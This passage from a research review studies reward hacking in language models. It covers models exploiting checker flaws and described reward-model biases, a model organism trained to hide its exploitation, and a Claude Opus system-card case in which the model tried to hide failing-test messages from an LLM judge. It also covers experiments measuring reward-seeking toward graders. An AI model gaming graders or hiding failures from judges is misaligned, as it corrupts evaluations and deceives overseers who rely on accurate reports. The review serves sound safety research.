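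Policies can also differ in whether they use the exploits they can find. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless their prompt told them to look for exploits. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13.

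When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded in about 35% of cases. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were similarly able to cheat but differed in their propensity to do so.

This result applies to learned judges only by analogy, because the checkers were programs and the difference between the two families appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before EleutherAI had trained GPT-OSS with reinforcement learning. It also does not show that Qwen 3 models resist hacking in general, since the only policy that exploited GPT-4o in Su's runs was a Qwen 3 model.

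Policies also differed in the experiments with reasoning judges. The policy that did so well on the separate benchmark started from Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues report that their two Qwen policies did not do as well on it, and they suspect that the starting model made the difference. A hacked run therefore shows that one policy can exploit a flaw under one training recipe. Researchers would need repeated runs with several members of a model family to conclude that the family is prone or resistant to exploiting a judge.

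### Biases a policy has read about

A policy that has learned to exploit some biases might later exploit others. To test people who audit models, Anthropic trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on invented documents that described 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate even when it does not belong in the dish. The model then wrote several answers to each of a set of ordinary prompts, and a classifier counted how many of the relevant biases each answer exploited. The researchers paired high-count answers with low-count ones and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They left five biases out of this second stage.

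Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model on five trained biases and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each. DPO increased exploitation of both groups. Supervised fine-tuning on only the high-scoring answers increased exploitation of the trained biases but reduced exploitation of the held-out ones. They suggest that their filter may have missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but not exploited. Imitating such examples would teach the model not to exploit that bias. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, so a bias that neither answer exploits has little influence.

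The held-out biases were absent from DPO, but the model had already seen descriptions of them in the documents. The result shows that training a policy to exploit some of the described biases can lead it to exploit others, but not that it can find a bias nobody has described.

In a further test that came closer to testing new biases, the researchers put news articles in the prompt. One article revealed a new preference, such as for bullet points, and attributed it either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Training made the Llama model only slightly more likely to follow the preference when it was attributed to reward models than when it was attributed to someone else, and the difference could be due to chance. In Anthropic's original model, which was based on Claude Haiku, the difference grew by 11 percentage points.

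A policy learning by trial cannot discover that a judge rewards chocolate in salad dressing unless it sometimes adds chocolate. A description of the bias can lead it to do so before it has received any reward. The classifier also rewarded exploitation directly, so the reward did not fall if the chocolate ruined the recipe. With a real judge, the bonus for exploiting a bias would have to outweigh any penalty for a worse answer.

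Seeding one bias and observing a second spread would not be enough to show that hacking generalises. Researchers would also have to check that the policy had not seen a description of the second bias, which is difficult because models learn from public text that includes research on reward-model biases.

### Evidence from large models

Most of the controlled experiments used policies with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The evidence for the largest models comes mainly from developers' own investigations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins far too often. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Answers in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other answers.

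OpenAI compared answers to the same problems and found that the reward meant to encourage this personality scored those with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The covariance condition links this kind of gap in average reward to amplification. During training, OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt specified the personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it.

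OpenAI thinks later training may have spread the habit further, because developers reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, and many of its fine-tuning examples contained them. A feature can therefore persist after developers remove the setting that rewarded it.

OpenAI's account is good evidence that a small preference in a reward can affect a large commercial model. It is weaker evidence that the reward was the cause, since OpenAI did not train a matching model without it. OpenAI also does not specify whether a learned judge supplied the reward or whether the answers became worse, so this is a case of amplification but not necessarily of reward hacking. Because the investigation started from a habit people had noticed, it cannot show how many other preferences in the rewards had no visible effect.

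Large models may also reason about how a grader will score them. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes an automated review of several hundred thousand training episodes. In roughly 0.1% of these, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text. In about 5% of sampled episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was thinking about a grader although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. A classifier labelled 0.5% of all sampled episodes as exploitative, including some in which the prompt did mention grading. Anthropic does not trust this method to give precise rates.

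These percentages count thoughts about graders, which include hidden tests as well as LLM judges. They don't measure how often models successfully exploit judges, since a model can think about a grader and still do the task properly. Anthropic found no increase in unwanted behaviour compared with earlier models, though it agreed that better measurements of gaming in training would be desirable. The card describes one clear attempt to get past an LLM judge during internal use. The judge kept rejecting the model's work because tests were failing, and the model tried to push the failure messages out of the part of the record that the judge could read.

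To test whether thoughts about a grader affect behaviour, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite content. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a feature $f$, such as a compact way of writing loops in code, and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. They then measured

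$$\text{grader gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \mathrm{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f)$$

where $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often a copy uses the feature. If the first copy uses it in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap. Because the two sources always disagree, the model can't satisfy both, and a general tendency to use whatever the documents mention cancels out.

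The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while comparisons that did not involve the grader stayed close to zero. Late in the run, the model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool much more than it had early on. In a check on gpt-oss-120b, training the model to hack rewards raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points.

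Højmark and colleagues told the models what the grader wanted, so the experiment does not show that o3 would discover a judge's real biases on its own. But it raises a problem for predictions based on exposure, which rely on the starting policy's propensity to produce a pattern. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader might start producing a new pattern as soon as it reads or infers that the judge favours that pattern. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a model on documents stating that its judge rewards a pattern, measuring how often the model produces the pattern before and after, and checking which measurement better predicts when exploitation begins.
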